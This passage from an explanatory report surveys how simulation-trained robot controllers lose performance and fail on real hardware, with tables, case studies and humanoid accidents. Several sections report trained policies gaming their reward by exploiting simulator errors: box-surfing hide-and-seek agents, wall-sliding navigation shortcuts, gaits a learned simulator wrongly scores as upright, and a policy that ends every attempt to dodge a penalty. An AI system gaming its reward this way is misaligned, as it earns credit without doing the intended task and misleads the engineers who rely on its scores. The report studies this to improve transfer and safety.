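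where E is the average over random draws of the n simulators and each maximum is over all policies. The bias can't be negative, because in every draw the winner scores at least as high as the policy that is best overall. On average, that policy's score in a draw equals its true value, so the winner's average score is at least that high.

In one example, a person sits in a catapult without knowing whether they are on Mars or Venus. They can adjust only the spring, and they want to be thrown as low as possible. If they choose the setting that works best over 30 random draws of the planet, the predicted height is on average about 0.9 metres lower than any setting can achieve. If Mars comes up too often in the draws, the chosen setting suits Mars too well.

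Muratore and colleagues also tested policies on two machines: a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre, and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, they failed in all but 2 trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on many varied simulators transferred in most cases. These results fit the theory, but the failures could also come from an ordinary mismatch between simulator and hardware rather than from the bias. The team suspected a wrong friction value in the ball simulator.

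A more accurate simulator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, note that training on one accurate model can produce a controller that performs better but transfers less well, because it is fitted so closely to that model. Training on more simulators reduces this bias, but only for the properties that vary between them.

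### How training exploits the simulator's mistakes

A controller can encounter a simulator's errors by chance, but reinforcement learning can also train it to exploit them. Suppose a contact error lets a simulated foot push off slightly harder than physics allows. An early policy triggers the error by accident and earns a little extra reward. The algorithm makes the actions that led to that reward more likely, so the next policy triggers the error more often. After thousands of rounds, the whole gait may depend on a push that the real ground can't provide.

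Simulator errors can also count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined simulated tests of more than ten models that control robots. In one attempt, a robot had put a can in the right place when the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single physics step, although no part of the robot was touching it, and the test recorded a failure. Training in such a simulator would teach a policy to avoid placements that launch the can and to seek out errors that earn reward. Even if the simulator's errors were at first as likely to help as to hurt, a trained policy would therefore encounter mostly helpful ones.

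A version of the simulation lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) helps to explain why this magnification is hard to detect. It replaces the largest error e with the average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model, and that average changes whenever the policy does. An engineer may find that a simulator is accurate for a robot's current, cautious gait, but this doesn't limit the simulator's error for the gait that further training produces.

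*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams against each other in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The simulation used MuJoCo, a physics engine also widely used in robotics. The seekers learned to get past the hiders' forts by "surfing" on top of boxes. The hiders learned to force ramps through the wall, out of the seekers' reach, by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle.

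*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect by running nine navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory and in a simulated replica built from a 3D scan of the room. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them at an angle. Models trained at large scale used this sliding to take shortcuts through spaces that the real robot couldn't enter, because it stopped on contact. Across the nine models, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Success in simulation therefore barely predicted which model would do best on the robot.

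After Kadian and colleagues changed a few of the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings for their high correlation, so this figure may be somewhat inflated. The rise is still large, and the team attributes the original discrepancy mainly to the sliding.

### The audit of a learned simulator for ANYmal

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and joint commands. To simulate two seconds of walking, it makes 100 predictions in a row, each based partly on the ones before.

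None of the tests used a physical robot. The audit's "physics" results come from a model of ANYmal that Singh built by hand in MuJoCo. A walking policy released by the Robotic World Model's developers fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so the model is at least good enough for walking. The audit therefore shows how policies perform when moved from a learned simulator to a second simulator, and results on hardware may differ.

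Singh first rebuilt the network and trained it in two ways, using the 200 seconds of simulated walking that the developers had released. Some versions were trained to predict each step from the true previous state, and others to predict eight steps in a row from their own output. The first method had about 10% less error over a single step, so a one-step test would have favored it. But it had twice as much error as the second method at 100 steps, and five times as much at 368. Networks trained only on true states never receive their own errors as input, so they don't learn to correct them.

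Singh then trained walking policies inside three of the rebuilt simulators. These policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in the simulators where they had trained, but in all 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model. Their simulated returns were between 3.8 and 5.1. A policy trained in the developers' original simulator had a simulated return of only 2.1 but fell in just 10% of MuJoCo episodes, so ranking the policies by simulated return would have put the best one last. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original simulator was used with a penalty for uncertain predictions, which may have lowered the policy's return. The rebuilt simulators had no such penalty.

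The recording helps to explain the failures. The robot never falls in it, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. Even when given the robot's true recent movements, they predicted at most 12% of the falls that were less than 0.2 seconds away. The failed policies' simulated states and commands also lay about seven times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy. A policy could therefore lurch into a position from which a real robot would fall, while the simulator kept predicting that it was upright and earning reward.

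Singh calls this exploitation, but some of the error would have arisen without it. Only about 13% of the walking speeds and turning rates requested during training were close to any in the recording, so the simulators had to extrapolate for the rest, whatever the policy did.

More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in the MuJoCo model, including clumsy and random movement, and trained new simulators on them. The best one predicted MuJoCo's behaviour more accurately than the original simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when Singh ran the developers' policy in it, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the original.

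A new policy trained in another simulator from this group exploited it in a different way. The penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each attempt immediately. Its simulated attempts shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh traced part of the problem to two mistakes in building these simulators, which had wrongly scaled inputs and too little training.

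The final experiment started from the original simulator, which did produce walking policies, and trained it a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 resulting copies predicted MuJoCo's behaviour better at 1 and 8 steps, but 13 no longer produced policies that walked acceptably. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this. Accumulated error may be part of the reason, since only 2 of the 18 copies improved at 100 steps, the length of run used in training. However, the 100-step error didn't clearly predict which copies would fail.

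Running the developers' policy in each copy and measuring how well it walked ranked the simulators much better than the 8-step error did. This was a secondary result, though, and the main comparisons, which Singh had chosen in advance, were inconclusive. All the copies also came from one original, so the test may only have measured how much each copy differed from it.

This lesson applies less strongly to ordinary physics simulators, which have laws of motion built in and can detect a fall from the position of the robot's body. The Robotic World Model has to learn from examples both how the robot moves and when it has fallen. Ordinary simulators can still contain exploitable errors, as the sliding robots and surfing seekers show, but they are unlikely to miss a fall altogether.

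### Why a wrong simulator can still produce a good controller

The simulation lemma covers the worst case, in which every error pushes the return in the same direction and can cost all future reward. A robot that recovers from its missteps loses much less. Suppose that no single error can cost more than the reward from k steps. The same derivation, with kR in place of R/(1 − γ), then gives

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γekR / (1 − γ)

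If a robot recovers within 10 steps (a fifth of a second at 50 steps a second), an error of e = 0.01 leads to a difference of at most 9.9, compared with 99 under the original lemma for the same simulator. This is one reason to expect a steady gait that can absorb a stumble to transfer better than one where any slip ends in a fall.

Total variation also ignores how close a predicted motion is to the real one. If the simulator predicts that a foot will land exactly 30.0 centimetres ahead and it really lands at 30.1, the prediction and the outcome don't overlap, so e has its maximum value of 1, even though the millimetre may not matter for walking. Lobel and Parr point to work by Asadi and colleagues on smoothly changing systems, where a nearly correct prediction counts as a small error.

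A simulator can also rank the best policy first when its predicted returns are wrong, because errors cause a bad choice only when they favour some policies over others. If it overstates the speed of every gait by 5%, the fastest gait in simulation is still the fastest on the robot.

In the ANYmal audit, a less accurate simulator was more useful. The original Robotic World Model had not been trained on Singh's MuJoCo physics and predicted it less accurately than the best of the new simulators did, but it produced policies that could walk there. Policies from this simulator and its two most lightly compressed copies still fell in 31% to 45% of episodes in the main test, which Singh attributes to short training on an old laptop. The audit also notes that a follow-up method from the model's developers transferred policies to physical robots.

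Stronger assumptions can give better theoretical guarantees. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) analyses policies trained across a collection of simulators. If the collection is finite or varies smoothly, the average loss per step, compared with the best policy for the real environment, shrinks towards zero as the attempt gets longer. A policy with memory can achieve this because it can adapt during the attempt. The guarantee requires the real environment to be in the collection, which no engineer can confirm for a physical robot.

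## How much performance is lost on real robots?

Published losses range from zero to about 75 percentage points. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) report one of the larger losses in *UniBYD*. They trained policies for robot hands with two, three and five fingers, starting from recordings of people handling everyday and laboratory objects. The policies succeeded in more than 95% of attempts in simulation. On the same tasks with physical hands, they succeeded in 26, 32 and 35 trials out of 50, an average of 62% and a loss of more than 33 percentage points. Tian and colleagues call this "a slight drop in success rate" in their main text and give the 95% figure in an appendix.

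The learned policy controlled only the hand. A conventional planner first moved the arm until the hand and object were in the same relative position as in the simulator, so most failures began once the fingers moved. In 19% of the trials the hand knocked the object away before gripping it, and in 9% it dropped the object. In most of the other failures, the arm or hand reached a joint limit and triggered an emergency stop.

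### Simulated and real success rates

Few studies report success rates both in simulation and on hardware for the same frozen policy. One that does, *ONE PHASE IS ENOUGH* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026), trained a robot arm to work directly from camera images. The arm had to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block into a marked position, and insert a square peg into a hole with 2 millimetres of clearance. Another, *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (Xie, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), gave an arm a stick to push and flip objects. A learned policy chooses where to touch the object and what to aim for, and a second controller uses a physics model to replan the motion about a hundred times a second.

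In *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso*, Johnson, Alessi and colleagues (2025) worked with Baloo, a torso with two air-driven soft arms that hug and lift large boxes. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm take over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand at a model abdomen.

Two more studies used the Unitree G1 humanoid. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained it to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, using cameras on its head and wrist. *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had it press a button and lift a box, but the upper layer of its controller is an ordinary program written by a large language model. The program reads the positions of the robot and the object and outputs commands such as a walking speed and a position for each hand. A frozen learned controller called SONIC turns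 those commands into joint movements. A performance loss in *HuGo* can therefore come from the program, from SONIC or from the way the two work together.

The table lists the main policies from these studies, from the best result on hardware relative to simulation to the worst.

| Study | Robot and task | Real trials | Success in simulation (%) | Success on robot (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
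| Xie and colleagues | Arm with stick turns a cube to a set orientation | 25 | 95 | 100 | +5 |
| Marangola and colleagues | Arm lifts a cube | 20 | 99.7 | 100 | +0.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | Arm with stick pushes letter shapes used in training | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rayyan and colleagues | G1 picks up a bowl within reach | 22 | 79 | 77.2 | −1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Arm grasps a retractor | 50 | 94 | 90 | −4 |
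| Xie and colleagues | Arm with stick pushes new letter shapes | 60 | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Baloo lifts boxes | 25 | 94.1 | 88 | −6.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | Arm with stick flips a block against a stair | 25 | 95 | 88 | −7 |
| Rayyan and colleagues | G1 walks to a bowl and picks it up | 30 | 83 | 73.3 | −9.7 |
| Marangola and colleagues | Arm inserts a peg | 30 | 82.3 | 66.7 | −15.6 |
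| Marangola and colleagues | Arm pushes a T-shaped block | 30 | 99.3 | 76.7 | −22.6 |
| Choi and colleagues | G1 presses a button (average of three programs) | 45 | 86.3 | 62.2 | −24.1 |
| Tian and colleagues | Three robot hands handle objects | 150 | over 95 | 62 | worse than −33 |
| Choi and colleagues | G1 lifts a box (average of three programs) | 45 | 70.7 | 31.1 | −39.6 |

These rows aren't a representative sample of robots or tasks, so an average over them would mean little. The apparent gains on hardware could easily be luck: a policy with a true success rate of 95% has a 28% chance of succeeding in all of 25 trials. Simulation usually overestimates performance, and in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than on hardware.

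Percentage points also don't show how many times more often a robot fails, which someone who has to stand by and reset it would notice first. Baloo's loss of 6 points doubles its failure rate, from 6% to 12%. With the T-shaped block, the failure rate rises more than thirtyfold, from 0.7% to 23%.

### Soft bodies and forgiving tasks

Baloo is typical of the evidence for the idea that a soft body makes transfer easier. Johnson and colleagues used none of the standard techniques for bridging the reality gap. They adjusted the simulated masses, stiffness and damping by hand until the motion looked realistic. The simulated boxes had evenly spread weight, whereas the real ones were mostly empty, with weights at the bottom. Even so, the robot lifted four of its five boxes in all 20 trials. All three failures involved the narrowest box, when part of the left arm jammed against a protective cover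 on the right arm. The team had added that cover after training, so it wasn't in the simulation.

Johnson and colleagues credit the soft arms, which give way when a contact is slightly off. That is mechanically plausible, but the evidence comes from one robot, and no rigid robot attempted the task for comparison. The task is also forgiving. In simulation, a fixed sequence of arm movements that never reacts to the box succeeded with 93.1% of 1,000 boxes, against 94.1% for the learned policy. If a robot can nearly always lift the box without reacting to it, modest errors in the simulator are unlikely to cause many failures.

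There is somewhat better evidence that simple contact reduces the loss, because Marangola and colleagues ran the same two training methods on easy and hard tasks. One method trains the policy directly from images. The other, called distillation, first trains a "teacher" that receives exact object positions from the simulator, then trains a "student" to imitate it from images alone. Policies from both methods lifted the cube in all 20 real trials. On the harder peg task, the direct policy's success rate fell from 82% in simulation to 67% on the real robot, and the student's fell from 79% to 23%.

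However, a policy can do well on an easy task and still be fragile. When Marangola and colleagues replaced the cube with four objects that neither policy had seen in training, the direct policy still succeeded in 89% of 80 trials, but the student succeeded in only 50%.

### Precision and long contact

*Play2Perfect* (2026) tested precision most directly, by having a robot hand insert parts into holes of different tightness. The hand succeeded in 10 of 10 trials with 10 millimetres of clearance, 9 of 10 with 2 millimetres and 6 of 10 with half a millimetre. In the study's real assembly tasks, most failures came during the final contact, when the view of the part was often blocked and errors in the simulated contact physics mattered most. With ten trials at each clearance, the trend could be partly chance. Tight holes are also harder in simulation, so the decline reflects the task's difficulty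 as well as transfer loss.

Other work on assembly also suggests that controllers lose performance on real robots. *CoRMA* (2026) reduced the loss compared with an earlier method but did not eliminate it. *SPARR* (2026) added a correction learned on the real robot and reached success rates of 95% to 100%, a relative improvement of 38% over the best zero-shot method. This implies that the best zero-shot method succeeded roughly 70% of the time.

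Yet tasks that need precision can transfer well. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes policies that use force feedback and can insert real parts with as little as 0.02 millimetres of clearance. One of them, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real tasks it had never seen. Force feedback gives a robot a way to detect a jam and correct a small misalignment that its camera can't show. The more precise tasks in the table also don't always lose more performance, since in Marangola and colleagues' tests it dropped more for pushing the T-shaped block than for inserting the peg. Pushing needs a long series of contacts, and each one can move the block slightly differently than it would in simulation.

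Sustained force seems to be a separate problem. SONIC has trouble maintaining the pressure needed to hold a box between the G1's hands, and Choi and colleagues found that the box slipped out more often on hardware than in simulation. The three box-lifting programs succeeded in 78%, 70% and 64% of simulated attempts but in 10, 3 and 1 of 15 real attempts.

A large loss of performance can have a small cause. Two of the button programs scored 90% in simulation, but on the robot one succeeded in 14 of 15 trials and the other in 3. The second program usually walked the robot to the right place, then stopped its hand a few centimetres short of the button. Choi and colleagues had the language model examine recordings of the real failures and revise the program. The model moved the target slightly further in and lengthened the press, and the revised program succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. This last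 result is not zero-shot, because the revision used real data.

### Vision

Some of the largest losses occur in policies that work from camera images. These policies usually contain an encoder, a network that turns each image into numbers for the rest of the policy to use. Teams often take an encoder that someone else trained on a huge collection of real photographs and leave its weights unchanged.

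Rayyan and colleagues tested how much the choice of image encoder matters, using an early version of their policy trained only to imitate simulated demonstrations. With the DINOv3 encoder, the policy fetched the bowl in 67% of simulated attempts and 57% of real ones. With SigLIP, it succeeded in 42% of simulated attempts and in none of 10 real trials. The simulated results correctly ranked SigLIP below DINOv3, but did not indicate that it would fail in every real trial.

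A change unrelated to vision had the same result. The original policy expressed its arm commands as changes from the robot's current posture. A version that commanded absolute joint positions instead scored 45% in simulation and again 0 out of 10 on the robot. Ten failures in a row make it very unlikely that either version was close to the original's 57%. They don't prove that either version never works, since a policy that succeeds a fifth of the time would fail all ten trials about 11% of the time.

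An encoder's training is evidently not enough to predict how well it will transfer. The best encoder tested by Marangola and colleagues was a DINOv3 network, which had 82% success at peg insertion in simulation and 67% on the robot. But a second DINOv3 network with a different internal structure fell from 73% to 3%, and a newer SigLIP encoder fell from 73% to 10%. Each encoder had 30 real trials. These results complicate Rayyan and colleagues' view that DINOv3 transfers well because it captures the geometry of a scene.

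*SimRetract* has the clearest evidence that irrelevant detail in the image can cause the performance loss. The full system blacks out everything in the camera image except the retractor. Wang and colleagues trained another policy without this mask and tested both on the same 50 real retractor positions, which two surgeons had chosen and the team re-created from photographs. The unmasked policy did almost as well in simulation, with 88% against 94%. On the robot, it grasped the retractor in 22% of trials, against 90% with the mask. An earlier comparison in *Zero-HLM* also suggests that the loss comes from the images rather than the actions, since simulated actions remained useful for training when paired with real photographs.

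A policy that relies on images can still transfer well if the simulator reproduces the relevant parts of those images accurately. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a simulator built to generate raw ultrasound images. A policy trained in it steered a real probe to the correct view in 390 of 400 trials, an unusually large test for this field.

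### One task, very different losses

Two of the studies together tested five policies for pushing a T-shaped block with a robot arm. Xie and colleagues' policy, which ran on top of a replanning controller, succeeded in every real trial with the letters it had trained on, including the T. Their comparison policy, which sent movement commands straight to the arm, fell from 83% success in simulation to 35% on the robot. Marangola and colleagues' direct policy fell from 99% to 77%. Their two distilled policies, which differed in whether the encoder's weights stayed fixed, fell from 94% to 30% and from 92% to 17%.

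The two laboratories used different sensors and tests, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. But within each laboratory, the loss varied by dozens of points on the same task. Labels such as "pushing" or "precise" are therefore a weak guide to the loss unless one also knows how the policy was built.

Harsher simulated tests may predict real performance better than ordinary ones. Marangola and colleagues changed the objects' weight and size, moved the camera, shifted the starting positions and pushed the robot, all in simulation. The distilled policies lost about 42% of their usual success and the direct ones about 14%, although the two kinds had performed similarly under ordinary conditions. In later real trials, the direct policies did better by a similar margin, but with so few tasks this could be a coincidence.

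### Why the published figures may flatter

Most rows in the table are based on 20 to 60 trials. Rayyan and colleagues report 73.3% with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 8 points, which is nearly as large as the loss in performance. Small samples can make results look better or worse, but teams are more likely to publish and promote the ones that look better.

Researchers also choose which tasks to run on hardware. The policies in *UniBYD* averaged between 72% and 86% success on the one-handed tasks of its own simulated benchmark, depending on the hand. The hardware comparison used only tasks with more than 95% success, so hardware success across the whole benchmark could well be lower than 62%. For box lifting, Choi and colleagues gave the language model a hint about how to bring the arms around the box. Without the hint, the best of ten programs had averaged only 25%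 in simulation with SONIC.

Results also depend on which trained policy is reported. Marangola and colleagues trained each kind of policy three times, tested each result five times on the real arm and reported the best, so their figures don't describe a typical training run. In *HuGo*, the best programs for the two tasks scored 93% and 67% on hardware, while the averages over three programs were 62% and 31%.

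The measured loss can also depend on how success is defined. *SimRetract* grasped the tool in 90% of real trials but kept the wound properly open in only 78%. A version trained without examples of recovering from mistakes lost just 2 percentage points between simulated and real grasping, but it kept the wound open in only 34% of trials.

Robots tested in laboratories get a good deal of help that they wouldn't get in a workplace. Baloo's boxes carried motion trackers, and cameras around the room gave the G1 in *HuGo* the exact positions of the button and box. Marangola and colleagues fitted their simulator to the motors and cameras of the particular arm they tested. Rayyan and colleagues' test was stricter in one respect, because their robot had to find the bowl in rooms it had never seen.

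Failures during development are the hardest part to correct for. The working cycle that Seo and colleagues describe can produce many failed transfers before the one that reaches a paper, and teams rarely count these failures. A published loss of 5 points may accurately describe the final policy but be a poor guide to what another team should expect on its first attempt.

Another bias makes the losses look larger. Many of the largest drops in performance occur in comparison methods or deliberately weakened versions of a system. Researchers have less reason to tune these, and their failure makes the researchers' own method look better. Careful tuning might have improved some of the policies that scored close to zero.

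### Walking

Locomotion controllers have transferred to real robots much better than these manipulation controllers. Rayyan and colleagues describe simulation as the standard place to train humanoid walking and give two reasons why handling objects is harder. A walking robot usually makes contact only between its feet and the floor, and its policy uses a small set of joint and body measurements. A robot that fetches things needs a simulator with many realistic rooms and objects, and with accurate physics for every kind of contact between them.

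Walking controllers now transfer routinely, and the clearest sign is that other researchers use them as ready-made parts. Both G1 studies in the table built a new layer on top of SONIC without retraining it. Ongan and colleagues' monkey-bar humanoid shows that the approach can work for much more than steady walking.

Success rates for ordinary walking are harder to find, and Figure is not the only one to omit a count of falls. "Routine" therefore means that robots generally stay upright and go roughly where the operator sends them, without specifying how accurately. Rayyan and colleagues treat SONIC's response to commands as the same in simulation and on hardware, but Choi and colleagues, using a version of the same controller, found that the real robot followed small walking-speed commands less reliably than the simulated one. An error of a few centimetres makes little difference when a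 robot is crossing a room, but it can leave the robot's hand short of a button.

*RESET* (2026) found a similar contrast when it ran frozen programs on four robots. The three with fixed bases lost 1 to 6 percentage points, with 80 real trials each. The G1 was tested on four of the eight tasks, and its success rate fell from 84% in simulation to 33% over 40 real trials. Balance, reach and vision could all have contributed, but the success rates alone can't separate their effects.

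## When does a failed transfer become dangerous?

Most failed transfers are harmless. When one of Choi and colleagues' programs stopped the G1's hand a few centimetres short of a button, for example, the robot just stood there. A failure becomes dangerous when the robot moves with enough force to hurt someone or damage itself, and nobody can stop it safely in time. A success rate is therefore a poor measure of danger. A humanoid that falls once in a thousand walks may be more dangerous than an arm that drops four parts in ten, because the humanoid may fall on a person.

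### Confident commands in unfamiliar situations

A neural network issues a command even when the sensor readings are unlike anything it was trained on, and nothing in its calculation marks them as unfamiliar. Many policies output a spread along with each command, which can be mistaken for a measure of confidence. Rana, Haviland and colleagues (2021) explain in *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* that this spread comes from the random exploration used in training and doesn't capture how uncertain the policy should be in a given state.

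Training also tends to leave out what happens after a failure. Seo and colleagues ended each attempt at the first sign of a fall, so their policies never practised landing. Training for acrobatic policies covers even less of a failure, because they learn to copy a recorded human movement and each attempt ends as soon as the robot strays from the recording. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a policy on front flips by a simulated G1. The policy completed every flip under the standard range of disturbances and physical variation, 86% at twice that range and 15% at four times. At four times the range, the robot hit its head in 62% of attempts.

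Feedback can make a failed transfer worse. Suppose a robot tilts forward and the policy responds by pressing its toes down. Normally the body tilts back, the next reading shows a smaller tilt, and the policy presses less. If something stops the body from responding, the tilt remains and the policy repeats or enlarges the correction. The motors may then reach their torque limits and have no torque left to counter the next disturbance.

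When a controller fails on a fixed factory arm, cutting the power halts all motion, and many of the failed trials in *UniBYD* ended in an emergency stop of this kind. A humanoid needs power to balance, so cutting it makes the robot collapse, as Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains. The fall itself can do harm. If the centre of mass of a 47-kilogram robot drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 370 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 4 metres.

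### The Unitree H1 incidents of 2025

In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1, a 1.8-metre, 47-kilogram humanoid, thrashing while it hung from a crane, which then crashed down and narrowly missed nearby technicians (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*). The robot belonged to REK, which develops fighting robots that people pilot with virtual-reality headsets. Its handler, Cix Liv, blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Nobody had independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

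Liv's remark identifies the condition that set off the thrashing but not the mechanism, so the explanation here is inferred from how such policies usually work. A policy for standing and walking normally trains with at least one foot on the ground, apart from brief moments in a run or jump. When a leg pushes down, the ground pushes back and the body moves. On a hanging robot, the leg meets no resistance and swings out, which twists the body the other way. The robot also sways slowly on its cable, and stepping can't stop it. The policy then receives joint readings from an unloaded leg together with tilt readings from a body that doesn't respond to its corrections, a combination that ordinary training would never produce.

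The same command also moves a leg faster in the air than on the ground. Suppose the low-level controller has a gain of 200 newton metres per radian and the policy outputs a target hip angle half a radian from the current one. The resulting torque is 100 newton metres, well below the 360 that New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives for the H1's joints. On the ground, much of that torque would go into moving the body's weight. In the air, it could bring the foot of a leg with a rotational inertia of 1 kilogram metre squared to about 3 metres per second within a twentieth of a second.

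Dynamic Business likewise describes a balance system caught in a feedback loop, but this is the outlet's interpretation, not Liv's account. If it is right, the accident had little to do with the reality gap. A good simulation of an H1 on a cable would probably have shown the same thrashing, because the policy would have been outside its training distribution there too.

The other case is less clear. In a video that spread in early May 2025, an H1 hung from a crane during what looked like a test at a Chinese factory. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) describes how it suddenly flailed its arms and legs and knocked over equipment while two men backed away. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, one of the men repositioned the suspension and switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt.

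The cause of this incident has not been established. Liv's explanation may not apply, because Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025) describes the robot as going still once the worker had it hanging in the air, whereas the July robot thrashed in that position. If the worker switched it off at that moment, though, the stillness is not evidence for or against Liv's explanation. heise online thought a coding error was probable, and Ngo cited only preliminary reports of one. New Atlas, without confirmation from Unitree, reported two other guesses, that a tether at the head had upset the robot's balance or that a program had not run as expected.

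Later accidents in public are even weaker evidence. In June 2026, a G1 kicked a child in the stomach at a show in Xinjiang, without serious injury. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes an accidental kick during a martial-arts display. Better transfer would not have protected the child, because a policy that reproduces a kick perfectly will still hit anyone who stands in the way. In August, a robot training for a competition crashed into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). A policy, a route planner, a faulty sensor or a person with a remote control could each cause a crash like that.

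### How small disturbances toppled ANYmal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, looked for failures under conditions that seem ordinary, unlike those of a robot hanging from a crane. Their main target was a walking controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The controller had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in real underground environments, and rarely failed in the field.

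They trained a second neural network, the adversary, to make the robot fall in simulation. Fifty times a second, it received the same observations as the controller and chose disturbances of three kinds:

- walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second in any horizontal direction, and up to 0.5 radians per second of turning;
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
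- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, about the weight of 1.5 kilograms.

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its 3-degree limit. Shi and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the adversary's output smooth, because real errors don't flip rapidly between extremes. They based the 3-degree limit on measurements of ANYmal walking on a flat indoor floor, where its orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost that much.

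The adversary lost reward for every step on which the robot stayed up, and gained reward for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. Shi and colleagues also tried the more conventional method of giving the adversary the negative of the walking controller's reward. That adversary never made the robot fall. It learned to make the robot follow its commands badly and strain its motors, which lowered the controller's reward substantially without endangering the robot. At least for this robot and this reward, training an adversary to cause poor performance was therefore not a way to find dangerous failures.

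With the better reward, the adversary toppled the simulated robot using any two of the three kinds of disturbance, though no single kind was enough. Such sequences of disturbances are hard to find by chance. On a simpler ANYmal controller, four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary with the same force limit toppled the robot every time. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple that simulated robot with joysticks, three succeeded.

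On the physical ANYmal, Shi and colleagues tested only the commands and the orientation errors, because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground when the errors could reach 3 degrees, but not when they were limited to 2 degrees. Both results matched the simulator's predictions. The test was stopped before the robot hit the floor.

So a sequence of small, realistic errors can topple a field-proven robot. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible", but they did not measure how likely such a sequence is to arise without an adversary. Their adversary timed every error to the robot's exact posture, while errors from a real estimator and a real operator are not coordinated in this way. The weakness isn't limited to neural networks, since the same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped under a conventional controller that plans its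 steps with a physics model.

The team then trained the controller further in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. New adversaries using errors of up to 5 degrees failed to topple the retrained version, both in simulation and on the robot, which an operator was also pushing. The retrained version also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. Retraining changed the controller's accuracy in following speed commands by less than 0.01 metres per second.

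That protection covers only the disturbances the team tried. In a demonstration with the simpler controller, retraining against pushes towards one side left the robot vulnerable to pushes towards the other. No adversary tampered with the terrain scan, which supplies 208 of the main controller's inputs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues extended the idea to the G1 in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025). They argue that constant interference makes a policy cautious all the time instead of fixing its weak points. They therefore penalize the adversary for every step on which it interferes, so it learns to act only when the robot is most vulnerable. The adversary can alter the policy's observations and commands, and training alternates between the adversary and the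 policy. They report that the physical robot then crossed difficult terrain and followed agile whole-body movements more robustly.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

If engineers can't remove every weakness, they can add something that takes over when the policy is out of its depth. Rana and colleagues blended a learned policy with a hand-designed controller, giving more weight to whichever was less uncertain:

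command = (h² × learned command + p² × hand-designed command) / (h² + p²)

Here p is the uncertainty of the learned policy and h is that of the hand-designed controller, both as standard deviations. Suppose the policy outputs a joint speed of 0.8 radians per second and the hand-designed controller outputs 0.2. If they are equally uncertain, the combined command is 0.5. If the policy is three times as uncertain as the hand-designed controller, the combined command is 0.26.

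To estimate p, the team trained several policies separately and measured how much their outputs differed from one another and how widely each policy's own outputs spread. In an unfamiliar state, each policy may be confident, with little spread in its outputs, but the outputs will often differ between policies.

In tests on a wheeled robot in a cluttered office, the learned policy alone hit something on both routes. The hand-designed controller finished them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the blend of the two in 135 and 117. On a reaching task with an arm, the learned policy alone succeeded 78.6% of the time, and the arm often hit itself or moved erratically when the target lay outside the region used in training. The blend and the hand-designed controller alone each succeeded 98.2% of the time. The learned policy added speed and more flexible arm postures, but the blend's reliability seems to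 have come from the hand-designed controller.

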